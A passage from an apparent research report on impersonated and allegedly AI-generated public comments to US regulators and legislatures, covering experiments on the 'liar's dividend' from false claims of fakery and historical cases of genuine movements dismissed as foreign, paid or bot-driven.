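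$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}=0.025\;\Rightarrow\;p\approx 0.15$$

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}=0.025\;\Rightarrow\;p\approx 0.95$$

The audit is therefore compatible with anywhere from about 3,000 to about 19,000 unauthorised emails. If all 172 people had replied and 60% had still denied writing the emails, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 52% to 67%.

Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the five people who replied were not a random sample. People who learn that a stranger wrote to a regulator in their name have a good reason to reply, while those who sent an email months ago and forgot about it have little. If only a quarter of the 172 emails (43) were unauthorised, three replies from those 43 people and two from the other 129 would mean that impersonated people were four and a half times as likely to reply, which is plausible.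 The bias could also run the other way, since invented people can't reply. Without any assumption about the 167 emails that got no reply, the unauthorised share of the 172 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

The agency's spokesperson, Rainbow Yeung, told Takemura that five replies were too few to draw a conclusion about the entire batch. Nastri said in March 2026 that staff were considering a more "aggressive" check and a secure portal for comments.

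The Los Angeles Times said that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger later denied that it had used any, though the company does offer clients AI tools that personalise messages. Planning Magazine reports that agency staff examined language patterns and metadata but did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails. Others were less careful. The headline on the reprint calls the comments AI-generated, and the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, does the same in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Whether AI produced the text has little bearing on the three people's denials that they wrote it.

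Nobody has shown that the emails changed the result either. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored trade article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant has an interest in saying so. The board also had legal reasons for caution. The US Attorney in Los Angeles had warned it that any penalty on gas appliances would bring a legal challenge, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. Two members would have had to switch their votes for the rules to pass, since one switch would have produced a tie.

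About 250 people joined the June meeting in person or online. Many opposed the rules because of the cost of upgrading their homes and the strain on the power grid, while others supported them. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club said that CiviClick's involvement "calls into question the validity of the opposition". It does call the emails into question, but the audit has no bearing on whether the people who objected at the meeting were sincere. Anyone who wants to revive the rules can now answer those people by mentioning the emails.

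In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast campaign and a similar one in the Bay Area. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun. By then, a state senator had introduced SB 1159, a bill to stop AI systems from counting as members of the public.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina emails

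The Bay Area campaign was much smaller, but outsiders know more about how much of it was fake. The Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron, organised the Common Sense Coalition, which used a platform called Speak4 to email board members of the region's air district. The emails asked for socioeconomic studies of new pollution rules. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), the law already requires the district to do them.

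The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors utilities and the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. Reporters at the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of them, or about 12%, had been sent without the named person's consent. "This was forged. I never wrote the letter," said Anthony Clewis of San Pablo. The comparable minimum from the South Coast audit is three in 172, or under 2%. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but Takemura notes that fraudulent comments like these may or may not have come from AI.

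In July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving near-identical emails in favour of expanding the Transco gas pipeline, a project for which the energy company Williams wanted local backing. Commissioner Dan Besse counted 1,000 to 1,500 emails. Some arrived at 3 a.m., and one came from the address "sexdemon@mocospace.com". When Besse and the board's Republican chair, Don Martin, wrote back to some of the senders, the residents said they hadn't sent anything. Martin told the company that they "didn't know who Transco was".

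Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reports three conflicting accounts of where the emails came from. A Williams spokesperson said that residents had completed and sent the messages themselves and might have forgotten doing so. Mike Atchie, who does community outreach for Williams, told the commissioners that outside groups had arranged the emails and that people had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". CiviClick, which delivered the emails, said that it was only a conduit and that a third company it couldn't name had used its platform.

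If Atchie was right, some of these people had once agreed to support natural gas generally, and a campaign later sent a specific endorsement in their names. Such emails fall between genuine messages and stolen names, because a resident who ticked a box about reliable energy has an opinion that Williams could fairly cite but has not told the county that the pipeline should go through Kernersville. The commissioners voted unanimously for a resolution asking federal regulators to deny the permit unless Williams resolved their safety and environmental concerns. Besse said the sloppy emails had not caused the vote, though they hadn't helped.

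### Sign-ins against Washington State's millionaires tax

In February 2026 the Washington State legislature considered SB 6346, a 9.9% tax on annual income above $1 million. Anyone can register as "pro" or "con" on a bill through the legislature's online form, which asks for a name and address that apparently nobody checks. The main barrier is a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated submissions. More than 61,000 people registered against the tax for the Senate hearing and about 19,000 for it, a record for the Senate. By the eve of the House hearing on 24 February, more than 100,000 names were on the "con" list there and fewer than 10,000 had signed in as anything else, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026).

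Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, then announced that it had confirmed more than 100 false "con" entries. One was in the name of Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored the bill. Another named Adam Glickman, a union official who said he was asleep at 4:32 a.m. when somebody registered him as an opponent, as The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports. Their denials are convincing, since both had publicly backed the tax. It is not publicly known who made the entries, and the motive is puzzling because anyone trying to pad the list unnoticed would have reason to avoid the bill's sponsors.

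The larger numbers are of duplicates, and the two sides counted differently:

| Who counted | What they counted | Senate hearing | House hearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invest in Washington Now, for the tax | Duplicate "con" entries | 15,573 | 22,251 |
| Let's Go Washington, against the tax | "Con" entries it could not verify | 7,929 | 13,966 |
| Chair of the House committee | Duplicates found in a first review | no figure | over 19,000 |

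Invest in Washington Now acknowledges that some of its duplicates may be different people with common names, but says that some names appeared 50 or 100 times. The second row is calculated from figures in KVI (2026), a talk-radio site sympathetic to the opponents. Let's Go Washington said there that it had verified 101,062 of 115,028 House entries and 53,430 of 61,359 Senate entries. The chair's figure comes from the Everett Post. In FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*, she said her staff had found the duplicates with "a quick control f". A heading in that article used the words "19k fake sign-ins", though a duplicate can be either a forgery or a voter who pressed the button twice.

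Removing all 22,251 duplicates claimed by the accusers from the list of 100,000 leaves nearly 78,000 opponents, compared with fewer than 10,000 people who had registered any other position. The list did contain false entries, but they could not have reversed the tally.

Neither side applied its test evenly. *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, objected that the fraud analysis came from a group that favoured the tax and had examined only the "con" entries. Opponents of the tax answered with social media charts that they said showed "pro" entries arriving during waking hours in India. Such timing is a reason to check the entries, but it proves as little about the "pro" side as 4:32 a.m. does about the "con" side.

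Suspicion of bots spread before anyone published evidence. John Braun, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that Democrats were blaming bots "even though the Legislature blocks bots". FOX 13 Seattle found that some people had added comments such as "definitely not a bot" beside their names. In March, *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. The public evidence for automation is weaker than that claim. GeekWire reports that many duplicate names arrived within seconds of each other, which a simple script could do without AI.

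The clerk of the House said his office was investigating, and the Attorney General's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny an inquiry. Meanwhile, the tax passed the Senate 27–22 and the House 51–46. The Spokesman-Review's *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot* (2026) reports that in July opponents submitted more than 500,000 signatures for Initiative 645, a repeal measure, nearly double the number they needed.

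The repeal failed in November. *Washington ‘Millionaires Tax’ is Upheld as Initiative 645 Fails* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that its backers conceded, and OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026) called the result the state's first vote in favour of an income tax since 1932. KUOW had warned in February that sign-ins mostly measure how well interest groups organise their members. Legislators would have been wrong to dismiss the "con" list as fake, since tens of thousands of the people on it were real, but the list did not predict the statewide vote.

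## How audiences respond when real evidence or real citizens are called fake

A council chair who blames bots for 5,000 genuine emails benefits only if listeners believe the claim or decide the facts are too unclear to hold against the chair. The best evidence on how listeners react comes from studies of political scandals. Researchers showed people a true, embarrassing story about a politician, added a false claim that the story was fake, and measured how much support the politician kept. For accusations against ordinary people, the closest evidence comes from social media, where users call one another bots.

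### Five experiments on politicians who cry fake

Between February 2021 and November 2022, Schiff and colleagues ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a report of a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The researchers chose politicians who no longer held or sought office, to avoid influencing an election. In four of the studies, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The researchers wrote these claims and told participants so at the end.

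One version of the claim relied on informational uncertainty. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, summarizes it as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". A voter who wants to be fair but can't tell what happened may stop holding the story against the politician. The other version, oppositional rallying, blamed the politician's enemies and appealed to supporters' loyalty. Schiff and colleagues expected the first version to work best on independents and the second on the politician's own party.

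Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers combined the four answers into one index and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The table shows the gain in support compared with staying silent, for the two studies that used both text and video.

| Form of the scandal | Politician's claim | February 2021 | November 2022 |
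| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text | Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video | Informational uncertainty | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video | Oppositional rallying | No significant gain | 0.14 |

In the four studies that compared the claims with silence, the average gain for text was 0.17 for the uncertainty claim and 0.21 for the rallying claim. In the February 2021 study, 44% of people who read the story and got no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read one of the two claims.

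The claims worked on nearly everyone. Rallying raised support by 0.28 among the politician's own party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party, whom the researchers had thought might punish it. But the politician's opponents moved on average only from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" when asked about support, so few of them would have voted for the politician.

The results for video were different, perhaps because people think it is harder to fake. The wording may also have contributed, since the politician only had to deny a story in the text version but had to allege a deepfake in the video version. The one exception, rallying against video in November 2022, came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. By then, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% in the first study to 8%. Schiff and colleagues could not say which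 change mattered, or whether the two samples simply differed.

Messages to a council are text, so the text results, which were stronger, are the relevant ones. The experiments don't settle how much of the gain depends on fakes being common, and that dependence is what distinguishes a liar's dividend from an ordinary lie. A third, text-only study of 2,996 people compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. The uncertainty claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, while the flat denial did not significantly beat the apology. But the gap between the claim and the flat denial was only 0.06 (p = 0.167), which is compatible with anything from no difference to a gap of roughly 0.15. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may have done nearly as well in the past. They add that flat denials may be more effective now than they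 used to be, which their design couldn't test.

People can reward a denial without believing it. Three of the studies found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The fifth used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words in the story, and the share who believed so fell from 44% to 36% after the uncertainty claim and to 35% after the rallying claim. Some participants may have given the politician credit for standing up to the press. Similarly, a resident who wants the depot might admire the chair for resisting "outsiders" while privately assuming that neighbours wrote most of the emails.

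The claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Only 23% to 33% of people who saw no claim trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty claim than after an apology, and 0.09 lower after a flat denial, probably because a politician who apologises confirms the reporting.

Fact-checking looks promising, but the evidence is limited. In one study, the politician's gain disappeared among participants who read the uncertainty claim followed by a statement rejecting it. However, the gain without that statement was only 0.08, less than half the average and barely distinguishable from zero, so the study doesn't show whether a correction would remove a gain of 0.2.

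The researchers also warn that their setting may overstate the effect, because participants saw the scandal and the rebuttal moments apart. In real life the rebuttal may come days later, and voters may have stronger feelings about a politician who is still in office.

### A newer test with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video offers as much protection as the earlier results implied. Participants had found half of the earlier videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have encountered before. So Grohmann and colleagues showed people recruited through German-language social media real clips of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas and Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their speech. Participants imagined finding the clip online with the allegation that the speaker was drunk.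 They then read, in the politician's name, either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

The deepfake claim raised ratings of the politician's leadership ability by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. It also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated. On a scale where 4 meant undecided, average belief that the video was manipulated rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey. Claims of fakery can therefore damage belief in genuine video, but the researchers estimated that this change in belief accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.2-point rise in leadership ratings, about a sixth.

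The total gain is about one standard deviation, ten times the gap between claim and apology that Schiff and colleagues found for text. Much of the difference probably comes from the apology. A politician who apologises after such a video in effect admits to being drunk at work, which hurts ratings of competence and reliability more than apologising for an offensive remark does. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so they can't show that the deepfake claim helped more than saying nothing. Their sample was also small (182 people, mostly students), and the experiment ran in early 2024.

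Someone who disputes the authenticity of a mass of emails has no real equivalent of the apology. The honest alternative is to acknowledge that many residents object and say whether the council will go ahead anyway. That may harm the chair less than admitting to drunkenness would, in which case the dividend from blaming bots would also be smaller.

### Warnings and labels attached to genuine material

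A politician may be able to cast doubt on a genuine recording without mentioning it. In 2020, when convincing political deepfakes were still rare, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, put a warning above some videos. The warning said that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said, but did not say that the video below was fake.

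The first experiment, with 1,396 people, used an actor playing a candidate who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. Half the participants saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. The warning didn't make people any better at telling the two apart. It raised their belief that the video was fake by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale for the real recording and by 0.5 points for the deepfake.

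The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among the 1,925 participants, 24.2% of those who did not get the warning agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who did. The share who later correctly said that Romney had at some point supported women's access to abortion was 14 percentage points lower among those who got the warning.

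The warning was accurate, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Ternovski and colleagues point out that a politician could disown a real recording by making true statements such as "deepfakes exist". The chair could likewise tell the local paper that software can now write 5,000 letters in an afternoon, and leave readers to infer that these letters were written that way.

An explicit false label has a similar effect. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a real video in which Frans Timmermans, a European Commissioner, argued for the EU's Green Deal. Some then read a fabricated fact-check that either accused the video of containing inaccurate claims or called it a deepfake made by "the climate lobby". Both accusations lowered the video's credibility by about the same amount, although people found the deepfake accusation less believable.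 The effect was still present three days later, and an accusation that arrived after a three-day delay also lowered the video's credibility.

The Dutch experiment also found no change in support for the Green Deal, so people can trust a message less without changing their minds about the policy. In the first wave, the loss of credibility was larger among people who thought climate change urgent, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They suggest that people who already distrusted the message did not need a reason to reject it. If the same holds for the depot, the chair's claim would mainly affect residents who sympathised with the objectors and believed there were many of them.

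Party loyalty can lead people to disbelieve real footage even when nobody has called it fake. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger asked people in the autumn of 2020 to sort real clips from deepfakes. Participants often rejected real clips that embarrassed their own side. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* gives two examples. Half of Republicans, but only 20% of Democrats, accepted a genuine recording in which Barack Obama hinted at a deal with Russia's president after the election. For a genuine clip of Donald Trump urging caution during the pandemic, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. The Trump clip flattered him, so partisans also reject real footage that makes an opponent look good.

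Newer studies suggest that people now doubt real material with little prompting. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* describes an experiment in which 1,800 people judged political images from social media, half of them AI-generated. As *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* reports, participants called 59% of the images AI-generated. They caught 82% of the generated ones but recognised only 64% of the genuine photographs, and they often misjudged genuine photographs that conflicted with their party's views. At those rates, a lot depends on how common fakes are. If only one image in ten were generated, people would flag 8.2% of all images correctly and 32.3% wrongly:

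$$\frac{0.1\times 0.82}{0.1\times 0.82+0.9\times 0.36}\approx 0.20$$

Four in five of the images people called fake would be real. That share could be lower, because people might well call fewer images fake if they saw fewer fakes.

KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a 2026 experiment at Utah Valley University in which almost 60% of the people who saw a deepfake video said it was real. Viewers identified real videos as authentic only half the time, and otherwise thought they were fake or weren't sure. The participants most confident in their judgement were three times as likely to be wrong.

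Disclosing that videos are AI-generated does not prevent them from making viewers doubt real ones. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed one group AI-generated videos, clearly disclosed as such, and another group human-made videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The group that had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgement. The experiment was small, with 100 participants, but its results agree with the earlier work on warnings.

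The newer paper *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A general warning that deepfakes exist made viewers think the person less guilty but did not affect whether they said the video was fake, whereas Ternovski and colleagues had found that warnings made people more likely to call their deepfake fake too. Perhaps the results differ because more people now already know that deepfakes exist.

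For text, the effect of an AI label depends on what researchers measure. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a random sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text labeled as AI-generated. They thought it less accurate than the other half did, but the label had limited effects beyond that. In the American experiment on policy messages described earlier, such a label did not make a message less persuasive. Both results can hold at once, as in the Dutch study, where credibility fell but policy views did not change.

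### Who gets called a bot

Social media users have accused one another of being bots for years, but these accusations don't reliably identify bots. Assenmacher and colleagues studied nine million such accusations on Twitter and found that "bot" was turning into a general insult. They advise against using the accusations to train or test bot-detection software. They also argue that researchers should spend less effort on detection and more on how dismissing human opinions as "bot chatter" affects the accused and public debate.

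The evidence that people suspect accounts they disagree with is weaker than it first appeared. Wischnewski and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree?*, asked 151 participants whether each of 24 Twitter accounts belonged to a human or a bot. The researchers expected people to suspect accounts with opposing views, especially when the account was ambiguous. They rejected this hypothesis for their main sample and found support for it only in a sub-group of Twitter users. In its own news item, the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021) stated the finding much more broadly than the experiment justifies. It said that supporters of the Democratic president tended to be suspicious of Republican content and vice versa, and it extended the conclusion to other countries and to every field in which people hold different positions.

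*Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 656 people tried to tell bots with political personas from human users. Republicans did worse overall and were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots. Both errors favour the participant's own side, the first by making it look larger than it is and the second by making the opposing side look smaller. Participants found conservative profiles harder to classify than others, so a different set of profiles might have changed the difference between the parties.

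More recent work supports the idea that party allegiance shapes what people think bots are and whom they suspect. Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025) surveyed 452 American Twitter users and ran a second study on a separate sample. Partisanship distorted users' picture of bots, their ability to identify them and their willingness to interact with them. Democrats and Republicans in the survey each thought that bots existed more to influence the other party than their own. Each side could therefore believe that the other's views came from bots.

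Encountering bots seems to make these distortions worse. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* that exposure strengthened people's biases about bots and their support for regulating them. Encounters with real bots can therefore make people less reliable at judging whether a stranger is one, an irony similar to the one Chesney and Citron noticed in warnings about deepfakes.

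People who reject a message for political reasons don't always call it AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a tweet about Sudan's war that included a recording investigators had found to be AI-generated. Commenters expressed distrust of the source in 37% of the comments and support for the person in the recording in 15%, but mentioned AI in only 10%. Most of those who distrusted the recording did so for reasons that would have led them to reject a genuine one too.

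Doubt about whether strangers online are real also extends beyond politics. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examined comments by users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Many wondered whether the other users they read or talked to were real people. These comments can't show how common the worry is, and people on a site full of generated video have more reason for it than most.

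### From one scandal to 5,000 emails

These studies cover some of the steps by which a false claim about bots could lead a council to ignore its residents. The table shows which steps they cover.

| Step in the depot case | Evidence from these experiments |
| --- | --- |
| The chair keeps more public support by crying fake than by staying silent | Good, but for written reports of offensive remarks by former politicians |
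| General talk of fakes makes people doubt genuine material | Good for video in 2020, mixed in newer work, and not measured for letters |
| People suspect opponents of being bots | Mixed, and only for social media accounts |
| The chair's claim makes listeners think that fewer residents object | Not measured |
| Other councillors then give the emails less weight | Not measured |
| Residents who hear the claim stop writing | Not measured |

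The last three rows are extrapolation, and they cover the steps that matter most for whether opinion counts. The experiment closest to the fifth row, the Butler and Dynes study described earlier, predates the current wave of AI. It found that officials who read one letter opposing their position were more inclined to think it a form letter, but nobody had told them it was fake. None of the studies above told participants that a protest was paid for, that a hidden sponsor had organised a set of comments, or that a foreign government was behind a movement, and listeners might react quite differently to each of these claims.

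A false claim of fakery may work better against emails from many citizens than against evidence of a scandal. The emails are text, the form of evidence that such claims discredited most easily, and they have no single original that a newspaper could check. Partial doubt was also enough to change a councillor's vote in the earlier Bayes example.

The main reason to expect the opposite is that the people accused are in the audience. Everyone in the scandal experiments was a bystander with no private knowledge of the facts. If 5,000 adults in a town of 40,000 adults each sent a genuine email, one adult in eight would know firsthand that at least one email was real, and most of the rest would probably know somebody who wrote. They might punish the chair for calling the emails fake, and no experiment on bystanders could detect that. This protection weakens as the jurisdiction grows. The South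 Coast air district serves 17 million people, so even if all 20,000 emails against its gas appliance rules had been genuine, only about one resident in 850 would have known from experience that any were real. If this reasoning is right, a regional agency or a national legislature could dismiss genuine opinion at less risk than a town council could.

A correction is possible in principle, but it takes more work than checking a quotation. Suppose a reporter phones thirty people drawn at random from the list of senders, and all thirty answer and confirm that they wrote. If a tenth of the emails were fake, the chance of that result would be about 4% (0.9³⁰), so it would refute a claim that bots sent most of them. In practice many people don't answer, as in the South Coast audit. Tracking down thirty residents also takes time, whereas participants in Schiff and colleagues' study saw the fact-check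 straight after the false claim.

### Whether people keep writing

The experiment that Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich planned bears directly on how residents might respond if they came to expect officials to mistake their emails for machine output. The survey would also ask how effective people think email is for reaching representatives and whether they support using it. The published plan reports no results.

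Talk of bots could make residents more or less likely to write, and a simple calculation shows how it could discourage them. Suppose a resident sends an email only when qv > c, where v is how much the issue matters to them, q is the chance that the reader takes the email as genuine, and c is the effort of writing. If c is 1 and q is 0.9, residents write when v is above about 1.1. If talk of bots cuts q to 0.5, they write only when v is above 2, so those with v between 1.1 and 2 stop writing.

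Those residents are disproportionately Lohmann's moderates, whose emails give the council the most information. If they give up first, a larger share of the remaining emails will come from people who object to every building project. The chair will then have more reason to discount the emails, and a false claim about who writes to the council could become more accurate over time.

But AI also lowers the effort of writing. If a chatbot cuts that effort, c, from 1 to 0.2, then even with q at 0.5 everyone above 0.4 writes, far more people than at the start. The rise in AI-assisted mail at councils such as Newport suggests that, for some people at least, easier writing outweighs any discouragement. On this reasoning, officials are more likely to get more emails than fewer, and to learn less from each one.

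## Real movements labelled foreign, paid or artificial before generative AI

Officials blamed outsiders for genuine movements long before generative AI. These older disputes provide evidence that the experiments could not, because files, audits and court rulings have since revealed what officials knew and what they did next. In each case, it matters what officials claimed, what evidence they had at the time, what later evidence showed, and whether the label changed how anyone in power acted.

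Most of the cases depend on whether outsiders caused a movement or amplified it. Outsiders cause a protest or a flood of mail if it would not have happened without them, and amplify it if they promote something people were already doing. Suppose a rival firm urges residents to write against the waste depot. If 4,700 of the 5,000 letter writers would have written anyway, the firm amplified the opposition. If only 50 would have, the firm caused nearly all the mail, though the other 4,950 people may still mean what they wrote.

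### Communists and the civil rights movement

In October 1962 the FBI opened a security investigation of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the civil rights organisation that Martin Luther King Jr. led. According to a House committee report in the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*, the FBI did so because it suspected that King was taking advice from two communists. They were Stanley Levison, a New York lawyer and close friend, and Jack O'Dell, who worked for the SCLC. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, believed that communists had real influence over the whole movement.

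In August 1963 the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division reported to J. Edgar Hoover that Black Americans had "never succumbed" to the Communist Party, despite heavy propaganda aimed at them. In a handwritten answer, included in APM Reports' *Other FBI files*, Hoover reminded the analysts that they had once told him Fidel Castro was not a communist, and refused to accept that Martin Luther King's advisers had only an "infinitesimal" effect. On 30 August, two days after about 250,000 people marched on Washington, the division's head, William Sullivan, reversed the assessment to appease Hoover.

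Hoover was asking how many communists were around King, while the analysts had asked whether the party had won over Black Americans. Two suspect advisers are relevant to Hoover's question, but they provide almost no evidence about why 250,000 people marched.

Later evidence also weakened the case against the advisers. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, examined two FBI summaries of the bureau's information on Levison and, according to The New York Review of Books, found no evidence in them to support his alleged relationship with the Communist Party. The FBI's New York office had reported on 14 April 1964 that Levison was not under party influence. That same month, Congress published testimony in which Hoover said that communists were influencing the movement. The historian David Garrow later concluded from informants' reports that Levison had helped with the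 party's finances in the early 1950s, so Hoover had some basis for suspecting him, but this had no bearing on the marchers.

The label led the Kennedy administration to press King to break with both men, and O'Dell resigned in July 1963. In October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King. APM Reports' *King's FBI File* describes a campaign to "neutralize" King that began with a search for communist influence and continued after that search had found little. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that the government had used covert action to disrupt Americans' lawful political activities, citing national security as one of its purposes.

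### Russia and the opponents of fracking

On 19 June 2014, three months after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, took questions at Chatham House, a London think tank. He said allies had told him of Russian disinformation operations that "engaged actively" with environmental groups opposed to shale gas, so that Europe would keep buying Russian gas. He then added, "That is my interpretation," according to Energy Voice.

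Rasmussen named neither the allies nor the groups, so nobody could check the claim. Environmental groups replied with an angry open letter, covered in Natural Gas News' *Environmental Groups React Angrily to NATO Chief's Charges*. Greenpeace said in a statement that the idea was absurd because it was campaigning for a ban on fracking all over the world, according to Interfax's *Rasmussen’s claim Moscow funds “anti-fracking” environmentalists absurd*. The worldwide campaign answers the charge that Russia invented the cause, but a group with a sincere global position can still receive help in one country from a government that stands to gain.

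Russia plainly had a motive, since it was trying to keep Europe tied to its energy supplies (Fortune, 2014). Later evidence confirmed part of what Rasmussen suggested. In January 2017 American intelligence agencies reported that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had been running anti-fracking programmes, and they linked this to Moscow's worry about competition for its gas. RT's programmes were open foreign amplification, but no public proof emerged that Russia had secretly organised or paid for the European protests.

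There is no sign that the remark changed policy. France had banned fracking in 2011 and Bulgaria in 2012, before Rasmussen spoke. The remark most likely affected the groups' reputation, and they could do little about it. Rasmussen had not named any of them, so none could refute the charge by producing its accounts.

### The cyberattack on the FCC that was an audience

On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver used his HBO programme to urge viewers to tell the FCC to keep its net neutrality rules. The agency's comment system slowed badly. The next day its chief information officer, David Bray, told the commissioners that a small group of antagonists had tried to tie up the server with a high volume of traffic, according to Next TV's *FCC Report Finds HBO's Oliver-Incented Deluge Crashed Agency's Electronic Comment System*. The FCC announced that it had suffered distributed denial-of-service attacks,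 in which many machines flood a website until it fails.

The timing suggested from the start that Oliver's appeal was the cause. He had made the same appeal in 2014, and the system went down then too. Fortune (2018) cites Gizmodo's reporting that Bray had allegedly also leaked a claim of malicious activity to a journalist that year, and that no evidence of a 2014 attack ever emerged.

The FCC's inspector general published an investigation in August 2018. Federal Times (2018) reports that the spikes in traffic coincided with the broadcast and the social media posts that followed it. Investigators looked for traces that a coordinated attack might leave, such as identical requests, identical browser details, or large waves of simultaneous activity, but found none, according to the extracts in PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*. The FBI had also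 told them that it had no intelligence about an attack. The investigators blamed a "flash crowd", a sudden rush of legitimate visitors, and faults in the site's design. Gizmodo reports that the FCC had given members of Congress false information about the FBI's advice.

Ajit Pai, the FCC's Republican chairman, blamed Bray for misinforming him and everyone else. Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democratic commissioner, called the claim "bogus" and said that millions of Americans had overwhelmed the system because they cared about the issue. The claim may have been a sincere technical error, because a flash crowd and an attack both look like a surge of traffic when a server is failing. But checking browser details and broadcast times does not take fifteen months, and an agency that wanted to know the cause could have corrected itself before the vote.

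The correction came about eight months after the commissioners voted to repeal the rules. The claim of an attack probably did not change that vote, which split along party lines, and the FCC went on accepting comments. But for more than a year, the official account blamed criminals for an exceptional surge of public interest. Investigators later found fake comments in the same docket, but these were a separate problem and do not support that claim.

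### The #ReleaseTheMemo hashtag

In January 2018 Twitter users began using a hashtag to demand that Congress publish a classified memo in which Republican staff of the House intelligence committee accused the FBI of abusing its surveillance powers. On 23 January two senior Democrats, Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff, asked Twitter and Facebook for an urgent forensic examination of "Russian bots and trolls" surrounding the hashtag (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Feinstein, Schiff Request Twitter and Facebook Conduct Investigation of Russian Bot Activity*).

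Their evidence came from Hamilton 68, a website run by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund think tank. It tracked several hundred accounts that its makers associated with Russian influence and displayed the topics those accounts were pushing. The makers kept the list of accounts secret, so outsiders could not tell Russian accounts from those of sympathisers or of Americans who posted about the same things.

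Twitter replied that its first inquiry had found no "significant activity connected to Russia" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). In a second letter on 31 January, Feinstein and Schiff (2018) objected that Twitter had examined only "original content" and had ignored whether Russian sources were promoting the hashtag. They were right on this point, because a hashtag can start with Americans and still be heavily promoted from abroad. They also quoted the website's caution that the content it tracked did not necessarily originate with Russian operatives. The earlier call for an investigation into "Russian bots and trolls", which was what most people had heard, had distinguished much less clearly between creating content and promoting it.

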